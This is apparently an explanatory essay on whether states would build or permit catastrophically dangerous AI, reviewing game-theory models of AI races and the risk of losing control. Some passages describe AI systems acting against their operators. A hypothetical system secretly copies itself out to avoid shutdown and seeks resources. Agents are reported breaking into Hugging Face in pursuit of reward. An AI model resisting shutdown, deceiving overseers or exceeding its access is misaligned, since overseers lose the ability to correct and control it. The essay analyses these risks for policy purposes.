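# Would states build or allow AI models that could cause catastrophe at home as well as abroad?

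## The question, and how a dangerous model can harm the state that builds it

A catastrophically capable model is an AI model that could cause, or help someone cause, mass death, the collapse of vital systems such as electricity and banking, or a permanent loss of human control. Some of these catastrophes would hurt the country that built the model as badly as any enemy. Some writers therefore conclude that governments will not want such models, whether or not a treaty forbids them. Their reasoning, the exposure argument, is that a state will not want a technology whose catastrophic effects would also fall on itself. The argument relies only on self-interest, so it should apply to the governments of China and Iran as much as to a democracy.

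In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) compares two kinds of race. In an arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but in what he calls a suicide race, both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. Tegmark counts the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every mental task at least as well as a person, as a suicide race because he thinks developers will build it before anyone knows how to control it. He thinks it is therefore in each state's own interest to set safety standards for its AI companies, as it already does for drugs and aircraft.

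Set out step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. The model could cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would reach the state that made the model.
3. The leaders of that state know this.
4. They care more about avoiding the catastrophe than about what the model offers them.
5. They can act on that preference.

If all five conditions hold for a government, it will not build the model. If any fails, fear of its own model will not stop the government from building it, though something else might, such as a lack of money or chips.

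Even a real danger does not deter leaders who dismiss it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that a moratorium, an agreed or self-imposed halt to development, can serve a state's own interest. But they accept that governments act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss the most advanced systems as science fiction because they have no experience of them.

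Even leaders who believe in the danger may run the risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* similarly argues that the prospect of general ruin will not stop a government that thinks losing its sovereignty would be worse.

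The choice also depends heavily on what leaders expect to happen if they abstain. If a government believes that no one else will build the model, it can expect to remove the danger by abstaining. But if it expects a rival to build the same model a year later, abstaining means giving up the model's benefits while still facing the catastrophe. This seems to be the weakest point in the argument as its supporters usually state it, and it makes a government's beliefs about its rivals nearly as important as its beliefs about the technology.

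A government is made up of many people, which can limit its power to act. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out domestic politics. An American administration faces an election every four years, and what helps it win may conflict with the country's long-term interest. Its leaders may also lack the legal means to stop a company, or may learn too late what the company has trained.

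### Building, permitting and tolerating

A state must decide whether to build a dangerous model itself, whether to allow domestic companies to build or release one, and whether to tolerate one built abroad. Writers often treat these three separate decisions as one.

Building is the simplest case, since the government funds the project and can stop funding it. But companies develop most leading models, and a government permits them by doing nothing. To stop them, it must pass a law, employ people who can inspect a laboratory, and win a political fight with an industry that warns of losing ground to foreign competitors. Fear that would keep a government from starting its own project may therefore not be enough to make it shut down a company's.

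Whether a state tolerates a foreign model depends on how much force or pressure it is willing to use to stop it. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* is a page from the companion site to a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. It supposes that leaders who believed their own survival was at stake would keep to a ban and treat any attempt to break it as a threat to their lives. That may be true of leaders who hold this belief, but AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which favours threats of sabotage against such projects, concedes that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they think either might risk war once the rival's systems were visibly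 improving themselves very quickly.

A government can answer the three questions differently. It might refuse to build a model itself, let its companies build one, and threaten a rival that tries to build one.

Allowing a model to be built and allowing its release are separate decisions, because they carry different risks. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer produces through long and expensive computation. A company that sells access keeps the file on its own machines, where it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and switch the service off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, including by removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Theft has much the same result, because a spy service or criminal gang that copies the file can use the model without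 paying to train it. So even a government that never intends to release its model runs some risk that unauthorized people will get it.

A closed model soon has a freely available equivalent. In 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, found that open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months. Its later measurements of cyber skills showed a narrower gap, but AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the larger jumps that the leading closed models made in spring 2026.

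### Who the harm falls on

Whether a catastrophe would reach the maker depends on what sort of catastrophe it is.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. Suppose a ministry sets a very capable system to speed up AI research and scores it on results. The system scores higher if nobody can switch it off, so it copies itself to machines outside the ministry and hides that it has done so. Nobody at the ministry wanted this, and no enemy was involved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. Developers may specify a goal that can be interpreted in ways they did not intend, or a system may learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training but different behaviour in use. In either case, a capable system may try to stay switched on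 and gather resources without being told to, because both help with almost any goal.

The worst cases involve superintelligence (ASI), which Roussel and colleagues define as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. People could not expect to outwit such a system after losing control of it, so Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a "public cost" that threatens both the developer and its rival. The exposure argument is much stronger on who would suffer than on whether loss of control will happen. Superintelligence does not exist. In surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, which Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. These figures are alarming, but they measure opinion. Rendall and colleagues cite more direct evidence from systems that already knowingly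 break rules in pursuit of reward, including the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Bengio and colleagues add that fear may not deter every operator, since some might understand the danger and decide that the gain was worth it.

Misuse by non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminal gangs or individuals acting without a government's authority, threatens some states more than others. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, part of a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, gives the example of a gang that could use a downloaded model to attack a large bank or an electricity company. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the expertise. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, worries that a model could supply that expertise, and that sooner or later one of these people would kill millions. Transformer's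 *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes him and notes how limited the evidence is.

A contagious disease made with a model's help would cross borders and might reach the country that built the model, but a cyber attack need not affect that country. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection, observes that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled crime and disruption and lack the capacity to respond. The state that built the model may well have better defences than the states that suffer from it, and its leaders may even expect attackers to target other countries.

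A government that fears terrorists could use its models has good reason to guard them, restrict who may use them and keep the weights unpublished, but much less reason to go without them. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor, similarly argues that cooperation between Washington and Beijing would aim to keep the most dangerous capabilities from third parties, without requiring either country to limit its own development. On this view, both governments could keep building such models even if they fully shared the fear of terrorists.

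Offensive power that stays under the state's command mainly threatens people abroad. One example is a model that locates an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that its owner could destroy them before they fired. Rendall and colleagues report this worry, along with the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could prevent even a superintelligence from locating them. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a small lead could grow into military dominance if one side automated AI research first. On that account, the danger depends on the gap between the sides, so China would be unlikely to lose its independence if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's.

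A government that thinks in these terms fears not having the model. Its exposure is indirect and comes through what others do. A rival might attack before the work was finished, or steal the weights. The owner might also use the model's power against people at home, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could serve a domestic dictator. That last possibility should frighten citizens, but the exposure argument depends on leaders being afraid, and a leader who expects to hold the power has little to fear from it.

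A single model may pose all of these dangers at once. The ability to break into networks is useful to an army, to a gang that has stolen the model's weights, and to a model escaping its operators' control. A state therefore cannot easily gain the military advantage without also taking on the risks of theft and loss of control.

### What present models can do

Part of the danger exists now and part is a forecast. In December 2026 AISI disclosed that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run. The testers had hardened the network, planted no route into it and given the models only an objective, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April AISI had said that an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, could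 at least attack small and weakly defended networks. The December result has limits, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human team defended the network, and a router fault gave the models a better start than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In biology the findings conflict. On a virology troubleshooting test, leading experts averaged 22% and the latest models 55% to 61%, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports. Yet when the non-profit Active Site set 153 novices to laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus, four of those with AI help completed the core tasks, against five of those with only the internet. That trial dates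 from 2025, and newer models may do better. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological-weapons project on its own.

### Reading a government's intentions

It is harder to establish what a particular government wants than what an AI model can do. Formal models show what a rational state would choose given certain values for the prize, the catastrophe and its chance of winning, but the author has to supply those values. Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 15%, based on surveys of researchers, and their model can't show whether China's leaders would give the same estimate.

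History is useful evidence because it records real decisions. Governments built, renounced and cheated over biological and nuclear weapons, and scholars can compare what they said with what they did. But these weapons are only loosely similar to AI. Nuclear non-proliferation relied on control of scarce materials, as Zheng Lefeng points out, and AI spreads far more easily. An AI model could also pursue goals of its own, which a warhead cannot do.

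War games show how people reason when they have to choose, and surveys show what people say they fear. But the players in war games lose nothing if they choose badly, and they are rarely the people who would make the real decision.

Official statements are useful mainly for showing whether a government has taken up the idea of loss of control. They are poor evidence of its resolve, because a government that intends to race benefits from urging everyone else to be cautious, and a frightened one may boast to avoid looking weak.

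A government's actions deserve more weight than its statements, because acting usually means giving something up. Rendall and colleagues cite actions when they doubt that the United States and China are really racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that the American government has let Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions. But a government may hold back because it fears the model, because it lacks the chips, or because it thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. In the last two cases, it may stop holding back once it gets the chips or changes its mind. The strongest evidence comes from cases where a government had the means to go ahead, had shown that it understood the danger, and gave something up.

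## Game-theory models of a race that everyone can lose

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. To model a technology race, a theorist decides who the players are, what each can do and how much each values every possible result. The theorist then looks for stable outcomes, in which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. Such a model can show how bad a government would have to believe a catastrophe would be before it chose differently out of fear, and what else might change its choice.

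### Racing by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Several later models build on it. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the result is a disaster.

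In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, which can be at most 1. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

This may still leave room for the exposure argument, which needs leaders who dread catastrophe more than defeat. The model defines enmity as the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster, so enmity falls if disaster gets worse while the rivalry stays the same. Two bitter enemies who both place disaster ten times as far below victory as defeat would have an enmity of only 0.1, and in this model low enmity makes teams careful.

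In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team then chooses a safety level equal to μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. If μ is 1, two fully hostile teams take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving their enmity removes the risk. With five fully hostile teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. More rivals make winning less likely, so the team expects less harm from being careless, while the advantage from a slightly higher score stays the same.

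Information can also raise the danger, which Armstrong and colleagues did not expect. The percentages below are calculated from their formulas, assuming fully hostile teams and a μ of 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race is usually safer when each team knows only its own capability. A team then gambles when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. If all the capabilities are public, the leading team gambles whenever the next one is close behind, which happens more often than a weak team winning. Publicity can still be safer than secrecy when enmity is low and capability matters little. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner of a large field is unlikely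 to be one of the weak teams that gambled.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They model two states, and a disaster harms both equally. A better score makes victory more likely, but luck also matters, and it matters less as a number they call decisiveness rises. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and 73% when it is 10. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then improves a state's odds by more.

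This changes the finding about information. In the settings that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, publicity is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, publicity is safer, because a state that knows it is far behind may give up, while one that only fears it is behind may gamble. They cite the missile race of the 1950s, when American officials believed the Soviet Union was well ahead and so built missiles quickly. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to America's 40.

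As the exposure argument predicts, Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that average safety rises, or at least does not fall, as the harm from a disaster increases, whatever the states know about each other. But a state that minds disaster less makes its rival less careful too. They suppose that autocracies mind less, because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, and they find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The evidence about war casualties may not apply to a catastrophe that would also harm the autocrat.

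A laggard, the state behind in the race, may respond in different ways. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a fully hostile laggard takes no precautions when the frontrunner, the state ahead, is within reach, provided that capabilities are public and luck plays no part. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a risky technology, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not deploy it unless it catches up, but a very hostile laggard that is close behind may gamble on deploying it. In *The IAEA Solution*, the frontrunner can sometimes secure a laggard's restraint by sharing other discoveries, although when the prize is large this works only for some sizes of gap between the two states.

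### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The states in these models choose how carefully to race, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the choice of staying out to future work. The exposure argument is about whether a state goes ahead at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) comes closer to that decision. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and one of the countries is certain to build AGI.

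The first country to get AGI receives a benefit, A, and the second receives a smaller one, B. If either accelerates, both lose c from the added risk of catastrophe. Two countries that move at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning is x, which is above zero but less than a half. Abraham and colleagues show that the outcome depends on whether a country's expected gain from accelerating while its rival does not, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is larger or smaller than c.

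If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the expected gain is 2. The table uses these numbers to show what each outcome is worth to one country, for a smaller and a larger loss from a catastrophe.

| What happens | Value if c = 1 | Value if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It alone accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

With the smaller cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does (7 rather than 6, or 5 rather than 3), though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. With the larger cost, they are in a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game or a stag hunt. Each prefers restraint if the other is restrained (6 rather than 5), but races if it doubts the other will show restraint (3 rather than 1). Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued in *The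 Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

In this model, no catastrophe is bad enough to make a country hold back once it is sure that its rival will accelerate. The rival's acceleration already causes all the harm, so the country might as well improve its own chance of being first. But a country that fears catastrophe more needs less trust in its rival to hold back. In the example, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than 2/c, where c is the harm. That threshold is about 67% when c is 3 and 20% when c is 10, so a very frightened government would hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race.

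That depends on each government knowing that the other is frightened too. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, or ways for each country to check what the other is developing. Their model also assumes that the two countries agree about the risks and rewards, which is a strong assumption for the United States and China.

They then let the choice repeat. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and until it does the countries earn ordinary returns from their existing AI. In the example with a cost of 1, suppose both choose a pace and keep to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it earns each country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, restraint must earn at least 1 more per round. So cooperation is easier while AGI looks distant, and a promise made early may not last once both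 sides think AGI is near. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up along the way and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result from a simpler starting point. If both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes. If only one side builds it, that side wins unless it loses control of it. If the risk of losing control is 10%, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because a state deciding whether to break a pause that its rival is keeping is choosing between the present situation and a gamble. Fear of defeat matters only when the state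 doubts that the rival is pausing.

### How bad the catastrophe would have to be

Roussel and colleagues, whose preprint has not been through peer review, take the idea furthest and ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a moratorium served each state's interest. Their two states either race to superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. Five quantities determine what each should do:

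- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better off the winner is than the loser. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- The catastrophe cost, C, is how bad a loss of control would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, sets how much luck affects who wins. It is the inverse of decisiveness.
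- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

A state that wins safely gets 1, a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, and both get −C in a catastrophe. If s is the state's own safety level and r is its rival's, the expected value of the race to the state is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

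When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), and the laggard has the remainder. A state that races while its rival pauses improves its odds by a factor of exp(B), where B is (1 − s)/σ. Roussel and colleagues then find the points at which a state is indifferent between racing and pausing. Writing P for its chance of winning when both do the same, it should pause alongside a pausing rival if:

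C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

It should pause against a racing rival if:

C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

Each state has both thresholds, so there are four in all, which Roussel and colleagues plot as curves. The figures that follow are calculated from their formulas for a race with s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1. Roussel and colleagues do not report these figures themselves.

Suppose victory (W) is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −C. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls to 0.5 when C is about 1.6. If C is higher, a state that trusts its rival to pause should pause too. At 1.6, the gap between defeat and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Anyone who takes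 extinction seriously would probably consider catastrophe far worse than that.

Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. It reduces the state's chance of a safe win from about 43% to 18%, but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the racing rival usually wins. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if C exceeds about 8.9.

A gap between the states changes the thresholds considerably. If both made the same choice, the frontrunner would win 73% of the time with a gap of 0.1 and 88% with a gap of 0.2. The table gives the value of C above which each state should pause.

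| Capability gap | Frontrunner, if laggard pauses | Frontrunner, if laggard races | Laggard, if frontrunner pauses | Laggard, if frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | below 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The frontrunner can be careful and still probably win. With a gap of 0.2, it should pause if the laggard does, even if catastrophe is no worse than defeat. The laggard will probably lose unless it takes a risk, so it takes a greater fear of catastrophe to make it pause.

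Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. In Preemption, mutual racing is the only stable result, which happens between evenly matched states when C is below 1.6. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, as in the trust dilemma, and evenly matched states are in this situation when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9 they reach Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. This requires a gap of more than about 0.13, at which the frontrunner would win about four times in five. With a gap of 0.2, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

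A smaller prize or more luck makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for level states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If W stays at 1 and σ doubles to 0.2, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, someone always builds superintelligence in the end, and σ affects only who does. Their description of σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all therefore doesn't quite fit.

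### Leaders who doubt the danger

The thresholds above assume that leaders believe a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they instead believe the risk is 1%, but expect the same gain in speed from racing, the thresholds rise sharply. For level states, the value of C at which a government should join its rival in pausing rises from 1.6 to about 38. The value at which it should pause while its rival races rises from 8.9 to about 171.

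In the formulas, s sets both the danger of racing and the speed that racing gains, so a lower risk means a smaller gain, and the first threshold rises only to 3.8. But a government that dismisses the danger presumably thinks safety tests waste time and expects to move much faster without them, so the higher figure describes that government better.

The first threshold means that level states with these settings should pause together if the believed risk multiplied by (1 + C) is more than about 0.39. A very high estimate of the harm can therefore offset a low estimate of the risk. A leader who set C at 1,000 would pause for a risk of only 0.04%. Disbelief makes the most difference among leaders who think losing control is unlikely and would be something like a bad war.

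Two equally powerful states may disagree about the risk. Suppose that both set C at 5, but one believes the risk is 15% and the other believes it is 1%. The doubter races whatever its rival does, since 5 is far below its threshold of 38. The believer would pause if its rival paused, but a C of 5 is too low to make it pause while its rival races, so it races too. One government that doubts the danger can thus start a race that the other thinks may end in catastrophe. This is a serious problem for the exposure argument, which usually assumes that every government can see the shared danger equally well.

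Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and conclude that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. But many of those warnings are about how likely the catastrophe is, which their model fixes at 15%. Because the likelihood is fixed, the model also cannot show how much it would help if only one government changed its mind.

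### A race that has already started

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that no potential catastrophe is large enough to guarantee that the players will hold back. In Tan's model, two players each choose whether to deploy AGI now or wait. The winner takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins both sides, whoever caused it.

Suppose a government expects that if it does not deploy today, its rival will deploy next month with the same chance of ruin. The expected harm from ruin is then the same whether the government deploys or waits, so it does not affect the choice, however large it is. The only difference is whether the government is first or second, which always favours deploying. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

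Tan finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Players deploy at the same point as before, but the technology would have to be more valuable to justify the greater danger, so more deployments are not worth the risk. Tan also concludes that a smaller disaster along the way would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would be just as large. On Abraham and colleagues' account, such a disaster could help, since it might persuade both governments that the harm outweighed the gain.

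Tan attributes the conflict with Abraham and colleagues to timing, since they model countries that have yet to choose, while Tan's players are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. But in both models, fear of catastrophe does not stop a government that is sure its rival will go ahead. The models differ on whether governments must expect each other to go ahead. Tan's model assumes that they do, so it cannot show that the expectation is correct.

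In the example from Roussel and colleagues, a state that paused while its rival raced reduced the risk from 15% to 12%, which was worth doing if C was large enough. In Tan's model, pausing alone would not reduce the risk at all. In practice, the case for pausing depends on how much of the danger a state can remove by its own restraint. It may remove some, because a rival racing alone may feel less need to hurry. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a frontrunner takes more care when its lead is longer.

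Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, and sharing the prize so that coming second is less terrible. Both remedies depend on someone who can enforce them against a powerful state, and damages would be hard to collect after a global catastrophe. Tan accepts that limit but argues that the threat of liability would still deter unsafe deployment.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

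The most doubtful feature of the model by Roussel and colleagues is how it treats a pause. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, but does so safely. This looks more like a careful race than a moratorium. Under a real moratorium, neither state would win, and a state that broke it would be the only one racing.

In a real halt, neither state keeps competing, so a state that breaks it is sure to finish first. With the risk still at 15%, its gamble is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. If both states value the present situation at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory, each should keep the halt if C is more than about 2.3. That is not far from the original 1.6, so the main conclusion still holds: a catastrophe moderately worse than defeat can make mutual restraint stable. But the threshold is now the same for the frontrunner and the laggard, because the contrast between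 them depended on paused states continuing to compete.

The threshold also becomes sensitive to how content a state is with the status quo. A state that values the present at 0.8 should keep the halt once C exceeds 0.3, but one that values the present at 0.3 should do so only once C exceeds 3.7. A government that resents its place in the world therefore has more reason to gamble than a contented rival, even if both fear the catastrophe equally.

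A real halt also removes Safe Harmony and Subversion. A state that stops while its rival builds has no chance of winning and doesn't lower the risk, so it always does better to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same conclusion unless disaster is certain. The claim that fear alone can make a state stop, whatever its rivals do, is therefore weakly supported. It needs a reason to think that one state's restraint makes the other's project safer or less likely to succeed.

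Roussel and colleagues also assume that a paused state runs no risk. But states have less reason to slow down if precautions work poorly. If a 5% risk of catastrophe remained even with every precaution, and racing gained as much speed as before, the first threshold in their example would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7.

The 15% is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues note that typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, and that an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. They choose a figure in between to represent catastrophes such as a permanent loss of control. With the same gain in speed, the first threshold for level states is 6.8 at a 5% risk and 0.3 at a 31% risk, so 1.6 is not a measurement. Throughout this range, the less likely leaders think the catastrophe is, the worse it has to be to restrain them.

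The models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues have only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would leave less room for a moratorium, in line with Armstrong and colleagues. More players also make it harder for a government to be confident that all its rivals will hold back. A government that needs to be 67% sure of restraint could rely on a single rival that it thinks is 80% likely to hold back. With three such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them would hold back is only 51%.

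Each player in these game-theory models is also a whole country with a single will. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, so their results apply to a government that permits an AI model only if that government could also forbid it. The game-theory models also have no separate player for a terrorist group that steals or downloads the finished system. Abraham and colleagues count such misuse as part of the shared loss, but that loss arises only if a country accelerates, so their calculation includes no loss from a carefully developed AI model that later leaks.

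In their model, Roussel and colleagues let each state choose only once. They accept that a real race would unfold over time, and expect that pausing would make sense until further safety work gained a state less than getting ahead of its rival would. A moratorium that both states entered willingly could therefore end while both still feared the catastrophe, if one of them decided that its own system had become safe enough.

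## Arguments about dominance, sabotage and a common enemy

In a formal model, the theorist sets the value of winning the race and the severity of the catastrophe separately. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two go together, and that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race will be disastrous for the states in it.

### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman respond to Americans who want their government to build superintelligence before China does, through a project like the one that produced the atomic bomb. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme of this kind for AGI. The case for racing depends on two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overpower even a nuclear-armed rival. The other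 is that states are rational and well informed, and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and describe three dangers that follow.

The race could cause a war, because a state may think an early, limited attack is safer than waiting while a rival gains the power to disarm it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but enormous data centres would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but it would expect that only in a close race, when neither side can spare time for safety. Espionage poses a similar problem, because the United States gains no lead if Chinese spies can copy its work, and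 China has more reason to attack if they can't.

The winner could also lose control of its system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its maker's. They also think a state could gain a decisive lead only if its systems improved extremely fast, because otherwise its rivals would have time to keep up or intervene. That speed would leave little time to learn how to control the systems.

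This strengthens the exposure argument, because a leader who believes that superintelligence could defeat every army in the world can't easily believe that his own country would be safe if the system escaped. But he can still believe that it won't escape, and Katzke and Futerman give him less reason to doubt that.

Even a state that kept control of its AI system could suffer a catastrophe at home if whoever ran the system used it to seize power. Katzke and Futerman direct this argument at Americans who want to win the AI race to protect democracy. An autocrat might worry too, because the official running the project could use it to replace him.

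Rendall and colleagues also argue against a race between the United States and China, and they add the simplest danger, that the United States might lose. They describe how a race could lead to war even if nobody set out to destroy an AI project. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger, and both may go to war expecting to win. A state losing ground may let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues cite *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Rendall's two co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for the claims that a race would take time and money away from safety research and encourage secrecy.

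In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Brundage warns that unbridled competition invites disaster, while Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 11%, so checks on compliance would not need to be very reliable.

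But they also give an example in which a rational government builds superintelligence. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance just as bad as losing control. Building is then the smaller risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials might think "Better dead than Red", which would mean treating defeat as worse than losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race.

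The result depends heavily on how leaders weigh these outcomes. If China were as likely as the United States to lose control of its system, the United States should abstain when it considers losing control more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. A government that thinks extinction is far worse than defeat would easily pass that threshold, but one that cares only about staying in power might not.

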